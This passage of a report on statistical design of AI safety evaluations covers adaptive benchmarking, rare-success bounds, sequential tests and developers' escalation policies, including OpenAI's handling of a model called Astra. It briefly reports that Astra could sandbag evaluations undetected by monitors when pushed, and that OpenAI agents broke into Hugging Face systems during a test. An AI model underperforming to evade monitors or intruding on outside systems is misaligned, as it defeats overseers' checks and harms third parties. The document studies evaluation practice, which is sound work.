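*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's overall safety, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. An answer provides information in proportion to *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). The best next question is therefore one that separates models well and that this model has about an even chance of answering safely.

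Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They estimated the question parameters from some models' answers, then ranked ten other models using only a few questions each. The table shows how many questions the method needed to reach a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical ranking.

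| Benchmark | Questions | Needed for 0.90 | Correlation, chosen questions | Correlation, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 (at 3,000) | 0.97 (at 3,000) |

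On HarmBench, random questions did as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench they did much better, reaching 0.90 after about 556 questions. On AIR-Bench, the advantage of choosing questions had mostly disappeared by about 50 questions.

The savings do not account for the data needed to fit the question parameters, which for AIR-Bench was 467,000 existing answers from 82 models. More importantly, a ranking shows which models are safer than others, but all of them could still be dangerous. Spagliardi and colleagues also tried fixed subsets of questions that can be reused for any model, removing questions that nearly all models answered the same way because these don't help with ranking. But if every earlier model answered a question safely, a new model's failure on it would be worth knowing about.

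Hsu and Shekhar tested their method of choosing questions for a confidence sequence on a simulated benchmark of 500 questions. They counted how many questions the evaluator had to ask before the sequence was narrower than a target of 5 to 15 points. They compared random selection with three ways of choosing questions in five simulated situations, and no method was best in all five. With the betting method, random selection was competitive throughout. In a separate experiment, choosing questions did much worse than random selection even when they gave the betting method each question's true chance of success. Every method needed more questions when the new model was very different from the earlier ones.

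Ling and colleagues similarly report that the advantage of methods that rely on past results can shrink when a new model is much stronger than the earlier ones, and that random sampling can remain competitive. These savings are therefore least certain for frontier models, which are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities. Choosing questions one at a time also takes longer, because the evaluator can't run them all in parallel.

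*CELEUS* (2026) builds confidence sequences for a model's score on a fixed pool of questions. Its guarantee covers only the randomness in which questions the evaluator picks, so it applies to the score on that pool, not to the broader skill.

### Rare successes

A precision rule tends to stop early when a model's success rate is close to zero, because repeated failures quickly produce a narrow interval. But even a 1% success rate can matter a great deal, because it gives the model a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and an attacker may be able to try that many times.

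The optstop package has a safeguard for this. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target becomes a 1-point one. The nine settings never triggered the safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a nominal success rate of 1%, in which 0.65% of the attempts succeeded. Without the safeguard, the package stopped after 120 attempts and estimated a rate of 2.7%, about four times the observed rate. With it, the package stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

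This test set the safeguard to come on at 10% instead of the default 1%. The estimate after 120 attempts was 2.7%, which is above the default trigger. If the package checks that same estimate, the default safeguard would not have come on, and the evaluation would have stopped as early as it would have without a safeguard.

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the success rate of a model that has failed all *n* attempts. The limit is larger for an evaluator who might stop at any time. The next table compares the exact limit for a fixed number of attempts with the limit from the confidence sequence in the previous section.

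| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit, fixed number | Upper limit, confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 42% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 11% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

By the same rule, a short safety test can establish little. A model that safely answers six randomly chosen questions could still answer 39% of such questions harmfully, even though six well-chosen questions were enough to rank models on AIR-Bench.

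The rule assumes independent attempts. If a model fails ten times at each of 30 tasks, the 300 failures put an upper bound of about 1% on its average success rate on those tasks. They are much weaker evidence about other tasks. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the evaluator has only 30 independent results, and the model might be able to do up to 9.5% of similar tasks.

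Ten attempts give little information about a model's success rate, even when some succeed. The UK AI Security Institute has a practice network on which an AI agent must complete a 32-step attack. If one model completes it in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10, the 95% intervals for their success rates run from 7% to 65% and from 26% to 88%. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but an exact test doesn't show one either, because a gap at least this large would occur 37% of the time if the two models were equally capable. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one, with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% each, takes about 57 attempts per model.

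In the 20/40 example, 3 successes in 10 are only 1.07 times as probable at a 40% success rate as at 20%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about which hypothesis is true. Six successes in 10 are 20 times as probable, which is enough for Wald's test to flag the model. The test can then choose between 20% and 40%, but the result doesn't establish whether the model's true rate is 40% or 80%.

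An evaluator who can't run more attempts could give partial credit for the number of steps completed. Pilditch recommends graded scores over pass or fail where the task allows them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which tests robot control policies, found that partial credit increased the savings from sequential testing, to as much as 50% on real robots and 70% in simulation. However, partial credit doesn't measure how often a model completes the attack. A model that always completes 16 of the 32 steps gets the same average score as one that completes all 32 in half of its attempts and none in the rest, but only the second can carry out the whole attack.

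## Escalation rules that AI developers have published

Many AI developers have published policies that explain how they test new models for severe risks and what they will do if they find one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023 and has since compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Several work like a two-stage screen, in which the developer uses a cheap automated test to help decide whether to run a more expensive, closer examination. The policies differ in how firmly a worrying first result commits the developer to the second stage.

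### OpenAI's two tiers of evaluation

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the *High* threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the *Critical* threshold creates a new kind of risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development.

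The screening stage consists of automated tests called Scalable Evaluations. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI tries to make this stage sensitive by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use the model.

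The confirming stage consists of Deep Dives, which include red-teaming by human experts and laboratory studies by outside groups. OpenAI says it now releases models too often to rely on slow tests alone.

The decision has four steps:

1. OpenAI decides whether the framework covers the model. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as some internal systems and updates.
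2. Staff run the Scalable Evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a Deep Dive.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

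The three choices in the third step match the three-way rule described earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say which scores lead to which choice. If no evaluation reaches its indicative threshold, the group "may" clear the model. OpenAI doesn't say what the group should do if a score is above the threshold. The group can ask for a Deep Dive if it needs more evidence, but it doesn't have to, even when the automated tests suggest that a model is close to Critical.

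The first step is also a kind of screen. The framework covers a minor update only if the model's abilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly, so somebody has to notice the increase before formal testing starts.

### How OpenAI escalated Astra

OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in August 2026. OpenAI had already said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, the lower threshold, in cybersecurity. The open question for Astra was whether it had reached Critical.

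A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called *zero-days*, of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
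| August 7 | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Astra might be Critical | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | Announced limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
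| September 3 | No new finding | Began the release |

The pause in training was also a response to a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August 7 finding came from several days of internal evaluations and from expert assessments. Experts therefore took part before the flag as well as after it, so the two tiers were less separate than in the framework. OpenAI also did not say in that post what result would clear Astra, so the confirming stage had no published cutoff.

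OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about *contamination*, which happens when a model has seen test problems or their solutions during training. A model that had memorized the answers could also score 100%, so a perfect score is weak evidence of ability.

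OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained full control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while using far less text. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

Twenty problems, all from the same program, are too few to measure a success rate precisely. But OpenAI had stronger evidence than the benchmark score from expert-led tests. In these, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system to gain full control of the system.

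A working attack on a real system is stronger evidence of a capability than a high score on a proxy. Its likelihood ratio is high because a model that lacks the capability is very unlikely to produce such an attack by luck. A failed attempt would have been much weaker evidence of safety, because the experts might not have found the best way to use the model. OpenAI still had to judge whether these examples covered enough systems to count as "many" under its definition.

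### Where the Astra case departed from the framework

Under OpenAI's framework, when a model reaches Critical, the company will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. With Astra, OpenAI paused only the work that lacked the new controls, and on September 1 it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether the controls OpenAI described in August and September count as a specified standard. That is open to reasonable disagreement, because the framework doesn't set out what a Critical standard must contain.

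OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, and Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra using the April 2025 definition. No replacement for version 2 seems to have appeared since. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post from November 2026, describes safeguards from training to release but is not a new version of the framework.

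Still, OpenAI went beyond the framework's requirements by tightening its controls as soon as it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for confirmation. This put the burden of proof on showing that Astra was safe and made the 25 days of further testing less risky. If OpenAI had waited for the September result, any delay in the confirming stage would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls.

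### A monitoring rule with a default

OpenAI has published a more exact escalation rule for a different purpose, which is to catch models that misbehave while the company trains and tests them. The August 18 post describes how it works:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it produces.
2. When a detector finds something worrying, automated investigators that use more computing power examine the model's actions and reasoning.
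3. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes.
4. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step sets out in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. People still use judgment, but they have a deadline, and doing nothing is not the default. By contrast, the Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for a Deep Dive and no default for an inconclusive result.

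OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The post doesn't give the detectors' miss rate, so readers can't tell how many violations never reach the second step.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, relies on *Critical Capability Levels*, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the developer takes extra precautions. Google DeepMind screens models with "early warning evaluations". In version 2.0, it gave these evaluations an "alert threshold", a cutoff for flagging a model that may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of testing.

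A model that meets OpenAI's indicative threshold may already have reached a dangerous level. DeepMind's cutoff has to allow for progress between tests, so it should flag models earlier.

Google DeepMind has changed what it does after an evaluation flags a model. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it promised to write a response plan based on the evaluation results and its analysis of the capability in question. In a post on version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described a broader confirming stage, in which it identifies the risks, analyzes the model's abilities in detail and states explicitly whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

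Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added *Tracked Capability Levels* in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that these levels sit below the Critical Capability Levels and trigger a "proportionate" assessment and mitigation process when a risk becomes significant. This gives the company a reason to act earlier. But "proportionate" is vague, since one company could consider a week of extra benchmarks enough while another could insist on a human trial.

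### Anthropic's move from thresholds to reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy came closer than any other major developer's to a two-stage screen with a stated cutoff. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this standard if automated tests showed a gain worth at least four times as much effective computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic carried out a full assessment if either condition was met and did not have to test further if neither was.

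Anthropic could keep a model's existing safeguards if it showed that the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next capability threshold. Otherwise, it had to upgrade the safeguards and, at the same time, carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

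The phrase "sufficiently far away" has no number attached, and it became harder to apply as models improved. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* reported that Anthropic had found it increasingly uncertain when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Before revising the policy, the company had already added another trigger. When it published its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that it had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the abilities of Claude Opus 4.5, "rather than rely solely" on its capability assessments. This trigger screens models by general ability, so it leads to a detailed analysis even if no test has found a specific danger.

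Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reorganized it around regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains the risks from its models and how it controls them. The current version, 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), has been in effect since July and includes rules for when outside experts review these reports. Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

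A developer that has to report on its models regularly can't skip the analysis because of a misleading test score, as it could with a screen. Unlike Anthropic's early policy, however, a report has no cutoff that forces a particular action. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

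### The EU Code of Practice and METR's sample framework

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety applies to the most capable models.

Developers who sign the Code agree to run *lighter-touch* evaluations, such as automated tests, at certain points in a model's lifecycle. They choose these points themselves, for example based on elapsed time or training compute, and must justify the choice. The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation.

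The developer also has to complete a full risk assessment, including rigorous evaluations, before putting the model on the market, even if the model did well on the lighter tests. A miss by the screen is therefore less dangerous than in a design where cleared cases get no further testing, but a miss during development can still leave a dangerous model in use inside the company.

The Code lets developers skip independent outside evaluation, an expensive step that is normally required, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. For developers who want this exemption, the benchmarks therefore act as a screen, with the earlier model's score as the cutoff.

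The size of the margin matters a great deal. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally capable one on five benchmarks with independent random errors. With no margin, the new model would score no higher than the other on every benchmark only about 3% of the time, because it has about a 50% chance on each. A wide margin would solve this problem but would also let through a model that is slightly better on every benchmark. The Code doesn't say how many points count as negligible.

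METR (2025) has published a sample framework based on the Code, with example wording and blanks for developers to fill in. It has sections on "similarly safe or safer" models, the timing of risk assessments, and the staff and resources that evaluations need. METR warns that the sample doesn't necessarily reflect what it considers a good framework.

A screen based on general ability can also be very simple. In 2024, Magic, a company that builds coding models, said it would put a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations in place once one of its models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Anyone can check whether Magic has met this condition. But such a screen can miss dangers in specific fields. For example, a small model trained heavily on biology could be dangerous in that field and still do badly on a general benchmark.

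### What the rules leave out

| Rule | Screen | Cutoff | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Scalable Evaluations | Indicative thresholds | The Safety Advisory Group decides, and a Deep Dive is optional |
| OpenAI, monitoring | Detectors and automated investigators | Not stated | Staff investigate, and pause if they can't rule out a violation within 30 minutes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Early warning evaluations | Alert thresholds, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | Further assessment and mitigation |
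| Anthropic, version 2.2 (superseded) | Automated tests and time spent on improvements | Four times the effective computing power, or six months | Full assessment |
| EU Code of Practice, exemption from outside evaluation | Lightweight benchmarks | Scores of a model already assessed | Independent outside evaluation |

None of these rules has a stated miss rate or false alarm rate. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", but its framework sets no target for either. Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it also depends on the base rate.

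The rules also lack sample sizes, and a cutoff alone doesn't determine how often a test gives the wrong result. Suppose a developer flags any model that succeeds on at least 30% of tasks. With 20 independent tasks, the test falsely flags a model with a true success rate of 20% about one time in five, and it misses a model with a true rate of 40% about one time in eight. With 200 tasks, both error rates fall below 0.5%. The EU Code comes closest to addressing this, because it mentions large enough samples and statistical power as signs of a valid evaluation, but it gives no figures and exempts its lighter-touch tests.

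OpenAI's framework also makes the second stage optional after a flag, which can raise the overall miss rate. Suppose the automated tests flag 95% of dangerous models, and a Deep Dive recognizes 95% of the dangerous models it examines. If every flag leads to a Deep Dive and the errors are independent, the procedure catches about 90% of dangerous models. If the advisory group wrongly dismisses one in ten correct flags, the procedure catches only about 81%. The group's decision is effectively another test in the series, and nobody has published its error rate.

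Developers also need to know what the screen misses. OpenAI says it periodically uses Deep Dives to validate its automated tests, which is the right idea, but it doesn't say how often it does this or how it chooses the models. If it mostly examines models that the tests flagged, verification bias will make the tests appear to miss less than they do.

A dangerous model might also avoid detection by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but it means a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models. A Deep Dive that relied on the model's cooperation would be open to the same error. The framework's answer is either to find a testing method that overcomes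 sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

### Judgment or fixed rules

The best argument for relying on judgment is that no single score measures what developers are worried about. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help that they could not have had in 2021. Its Critical cyber threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. A developer might have evidence from benchmarks, expert attacks, laboratory studies and user reports, and there is no agreed formula for combining them.

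A fixed rule based on ExploitBench would have correctly flagged Astra, but the score might have reflected memorized answers. People had to notice this possibility, design a new test, and decide how much weight to give an attack on a browser. A developer who commits to a benchmark and a cutoff for two years could also find that every new model passes the cutoff easily, or that the benchmark no longer covers the most dangerous skills.

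Error rates are also hard to set honestly. Estimating a screen's sensitivity requires examples of dangerous models, and until recently there were none to test. Developers can train a model to have a dangerous ability as a positive control, but it may behave differently from one that acquires the ability in ordinary training. A framework that stated a 5% miss rate without such evidence would look more precise than it was.

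One argument against relying on judgment is that the people who make escalation decisions work for the company that a delay would hurt. Drug trials limit this problem with preset stopping rules and an independent committee. OpenAI's advisory group consists of the company's own leaders, and its framework gives them no preset stopping rules.

Decisions that rely on judgment also depend on who makes them. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell how such a change would affect the next decision. If a flag automatically led to a specified test, who was in charge would matter less.

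Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the framework better than its predecessor but underspecified. He pointed out that its sections on safeguards don't say how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Escalation rules have the same problem if they let a company respond to a flag in any way it considers reasonable, because nobody can then show that the company broke them.

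In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI called for shared industry standards, including capability thresholds, and acknowledged that interpreting them would take judgment.

The two sides are partly arguing about different stages. Deciding whether a model is dangerous requires weighing many kinds of evidence, and a fixed formula would probably do it badly. Deciding whether to look more closely is much simpler. A developer can promise an expert assessment of any model that scores above 30% on a certain test without defining "meaningful help." If the test is contaminated, the result is an unnecessary assessment, which is usually much less harmful than missing a dangerous model.

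A fixed rule can also leave room for expert judgment. Experts could escalate a model that scores below the cutoff, for instance because they suspect sandbagging, but could not dismiss one that scores above it. Their judgment could then increase the number of dangerous models that reach the confirming stage but not reduce it. Developers would also have to assess more safe models, possibly many more if the cutoff were so low that every new model crossed it. A developer could still change the cutoff, as long as it did so before testing the next model.

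## Designing an escalation rule with stated error rates

A developer can write an escalation rule whose error rates an outsider could check. The rule has to specify which success rates count as acceptable and which as alarming, the errors allowed at each stage, the schedule of tests, and the response to an unclear result. In the example below, the screening stage tests whether a model can break into practice servers, and the confirming stage is a trial of how much the model helps people. The developer wants to miss at most 5% of dangerous models.

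### Choosing the two success rates

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises experts to agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, because a dispute does much more damage once the results are in. It also recommends testing somewhat below the dangerous level to see how fast a model is approaching it.

The alarming rate should correspond to some amount of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm done by each success, then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. For example, if there were 200 attacks a year and each success did $10 million of damage, a 40% success rate would mean $800 million of damage a year before the subtraction, and a 20% rate would mean $400 million.

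Anterola and colleagues fill in such a model for cyberattacks, but they describe their inputs as illustrative and warn that success on a practice network is not a direct estimate of success against real targets. They conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. The 20% and 40% rates are therefore judgments. The error rates below measure how well the tests distinguish those two rates, but they can't show that 40% was the right threshold for the alarm.

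### The screening stage

A screen should rarely miss a dangerous model, because nothing later corrects a miss, but it can tolerate more false alarms. Suppose the developer allows 1% misses and 10% false alarms. In Wald's test, the upper boundary becomes ln(0.99/0.10) = 2.29 and the lower one ln(0.01/0.90) = −4.50. Each success still adds 0.693 to the running total, and each failure subtracts 0.288. The table shows the average number of attempts, ignoring overshoot, which adds about three attempts.

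| False alarms allowed | Misses allowed | Boundaries | Attempts at a 40% rate | Attempts at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.94 and −2.94 | 25 | 29 |
| 10% | 1% | 2.29 and −4.50 | 21 | 42 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.60 and −4.60 | 43 | 49 |

The screen takes twice as long to clear a safe model as to flag a dangerous one, because clearing requires stronger evidence. Four straight successes are enough to flag a model, while clearing one takes at least 16 straight failures. A fixed test with the same error limits needs about 69 attempts whatever the model's ability. The screen flags a model with a true success rate of 30%, which lies between the two hypotheses, about 70% of the time.

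The screen also needs a cap on the number of attempts. If the developer stops after 100 attempts and escalates any model whose result is still undecided, the miss rate can't rise. By a normal approximation, about 4% of safe models would reach the cap without a decision and become extra false alarms.

Ham and colleagues handle the cap differently, by reserving part of each error allowance for a fixed-size test at the end, which decides the cases that never reached a boundary. If the developer splits both allowances in half, the fixed test needs about 93 attempts, so the screen can end there and still meet both error limits. The boundaries must be wider apart, which raises the average to about 28 attempts at a 40% rate and as many as 53 at a 20% rate.

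### The confirming stage

The screen may miss up to 1% of dangerous models, so the confirming study may miss at most 4%. The total then stays within 5% whether or not the errors at the two stages are independent.

If the confirming trial has a 5% false alarm rate, the procedure wrongly confirms between 0.5% and 5% of safe models. The lower figure applies if the two stages' errors are independent, and the higher applies if the screen also flags every safe model that the trial would wrongly confirm. A much bigger problem is that 10% of safe models go through an unnecessary trial.

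### Ten checkpoints

Developers repeatedly test saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a developer screens ten checkpoints of a safe model, and each screen has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The errors are probably not independent, since successive checkpoints share most of their training and face the same tasks. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one false alarm would stay at 10%. A developer who doesn't know the correlation can set the false alarm rate at 1% per checkpoint, which keeps the chance across ten checkpoints at or below 10%. Flagging a dangerous model then takes twice as many attempts, as the last row of the table shows.

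Google DeepMind reduces the number of full assessments by first checking whether anything important has changed. After a round of post-training, it looks at facts such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the dangerous level. It commits to a new full assessment only if the model has become materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

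If a model reaches an alert threshold but turns out to be far from the dangerous level, Google DeepMind may change the threshold. This makes sense if the confirming study was accurate, since the old threshold would flag every later checkpoint. But a developer who raises the threshold after each inconvenient flag ends up with a screen that flags nothing. The confirming study should justify a higher threshold only if it meets its stated miss rate.

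### Cumulative-sum charts

Ten separate tests also waste information. Three slightly high results in a row may mean more than one very high result, but with a separate cutoff at each checkpoint, all three count as clearances. The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem for factory inspection in 1954 with the *cumulative-sum chart*.

Suppose each checkpoint gets 20 attempts. An acceptable model averages 4 successes and an alarming one averages 8, so the developer uses the midpoint, 6, as a reference value. After each checkpoint, the developer adds the number of successes to a running total, subtracts 6, and resets any negative total to zero. The developer raises a flag if the total is 4 or more.

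| Checkpoint | Successes in 20 attempts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 (flag) |

The reset is the main difference from Wald's test. Without it, a long run of weak early checkpoints would push the total far below zero, and a later rise in ability would have to make up that deficit before the chart showed the rise.

Page judged such charts by their *average run length*, the expected amount of inspection before a flag. The run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. The chart above gives a false alarm about once in 200 checkpoints if the success rate stays at 20%. If the rate jumps to 40%, the chart flags the change in 2.5 checkpoints on average. Applying a cutoff of 9 successes to each checkpoint separately is about as fast, but it gives twice as many false alarms and wouldn't have flagged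 the model in the table.

A small batch can't replace the full screen, because a model that jumps to 40% still gets past its first checkpoint on the chart three times out of four. The chart is suited to watching for a rise between full screens, while decisions about release call for the full screen.

Sometimes the worry is the speed of progress rather than its level. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring progress, establishing its usual trend, and raising an alarm when a new model breaks that trend. A cumulative-sum chart could do this if the developer subtracts the trend's predicted gain instead of a fixed reference value.

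### Safety buffers and testing intervals

A model that passes one test can become dangerous before the next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly. They therefore set the test's cutoff far enough below the capability threshold to leave time for safeguards. They measure this gap, called a *safety buffer*, in months or in effective computing power.

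The buffer has to cover the growth that can happen between two tests, plus the growth while the developer responds to a flag:

buffer = growth per month × (months between tests + months needed to respond)

Suppose the capability threshold is a 40% success rate, the rate can grow by 3 percentage points a month, and the developer needs one month to put safeguards in place. The next table gives the success rate the screen has to catch, with a 1% miss rate and a 10% false alarm rate as before. The last two columns describe a year of testing a model whose success rate stays at 20%.

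| Months between tests | Buffer | Rate the screen must catch | Attempts to clear a safe model | Attempts per year | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 34% | 80 | 960 | 72% |
| 2 | 9 points | 31% | 125 | 750 | 47% |
| 3 | 12 points | 28% | 225 | 900 | 34% |
| 6 | 21 points | 19% | impossible | – | – |

With tests every six months, the screen would have to flag a model that is below the acceptable rate, so no number of attempts would help. Testing every month avoids this but gives a safe model twelve chances a year to raise a false alarm. In this example, testing every two months takes the fewest attempts.

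The buffer will be too small if the rate grows faster than estimated. If it grows by 5 points a month instead of 3, a model that just passes a quarterly test at 28% will be at 48% four months later, when the developer finishes responding.

METR found that nine of twelve published safety policies address how often the developer will test. In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the current version, it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes an earlier version with similar wording for not explaining what the buffer is or what determines the testing frequency. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version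 3.0 of its policy, but this reporting schedule doesn't set a distance from a threshold.

### How late a warning can come

The table assumes that the screen almost always catches a model that has reached the chosen rate. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when tests are less reliable. They place danger on a single scale and assume that tests sit along it, each able to reveal a certain level. A model fails every test above its true level and may also fail some tests below it. If *k* measures how densely good tests cover the scale, the chance that a model at level *y* has crossed the threshold *y*\* without any test showing it is

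e^(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*))

In their example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the models' danger rises one level per time step. With good tests, equivalent to a *k* of 2, the developer learns of the crossing half a step late on average. With tests a quarter as good, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and the developer never notices the crossing in just under 10% of cases. If the developer has few tests above level 6, the chance of never noticing is about 40% with the weaker tests and about 10% with the better ones.

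The same formula gives the size of the buffer. To have a 95% chance of a warning before the threshold, the developer needs good tests across a distance of about 3/*k* below it, plus the growth between two rounds of testing. If *k* is 2 and testing takes place once per step, the buffer is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 levels. If *k* is 0.5, it is 6 + 1 = 7 levels, which is more than the distance from zero to the threshold. A developer therefore can't make up for weak tests with a larger buffer.

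Bova and colleagues warn against putting every test near the threshold, because the developer then can't see the trend leading up to it. If every test is near the current frontier, the developer has no tests ready when ability jumps. They also find that a developer who starts building tests late needs to invest more in a shorter time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

The model has not been fitted to real evaluations because *k* can't be determined from published results. It also assumes that tests never give false alarms. It can show how delay depends on test quality, but its numbers don't describe any actual developer.

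### When the confirming study is unclear

Even a large, careful confirming study can fail to settle the question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety classifiers.

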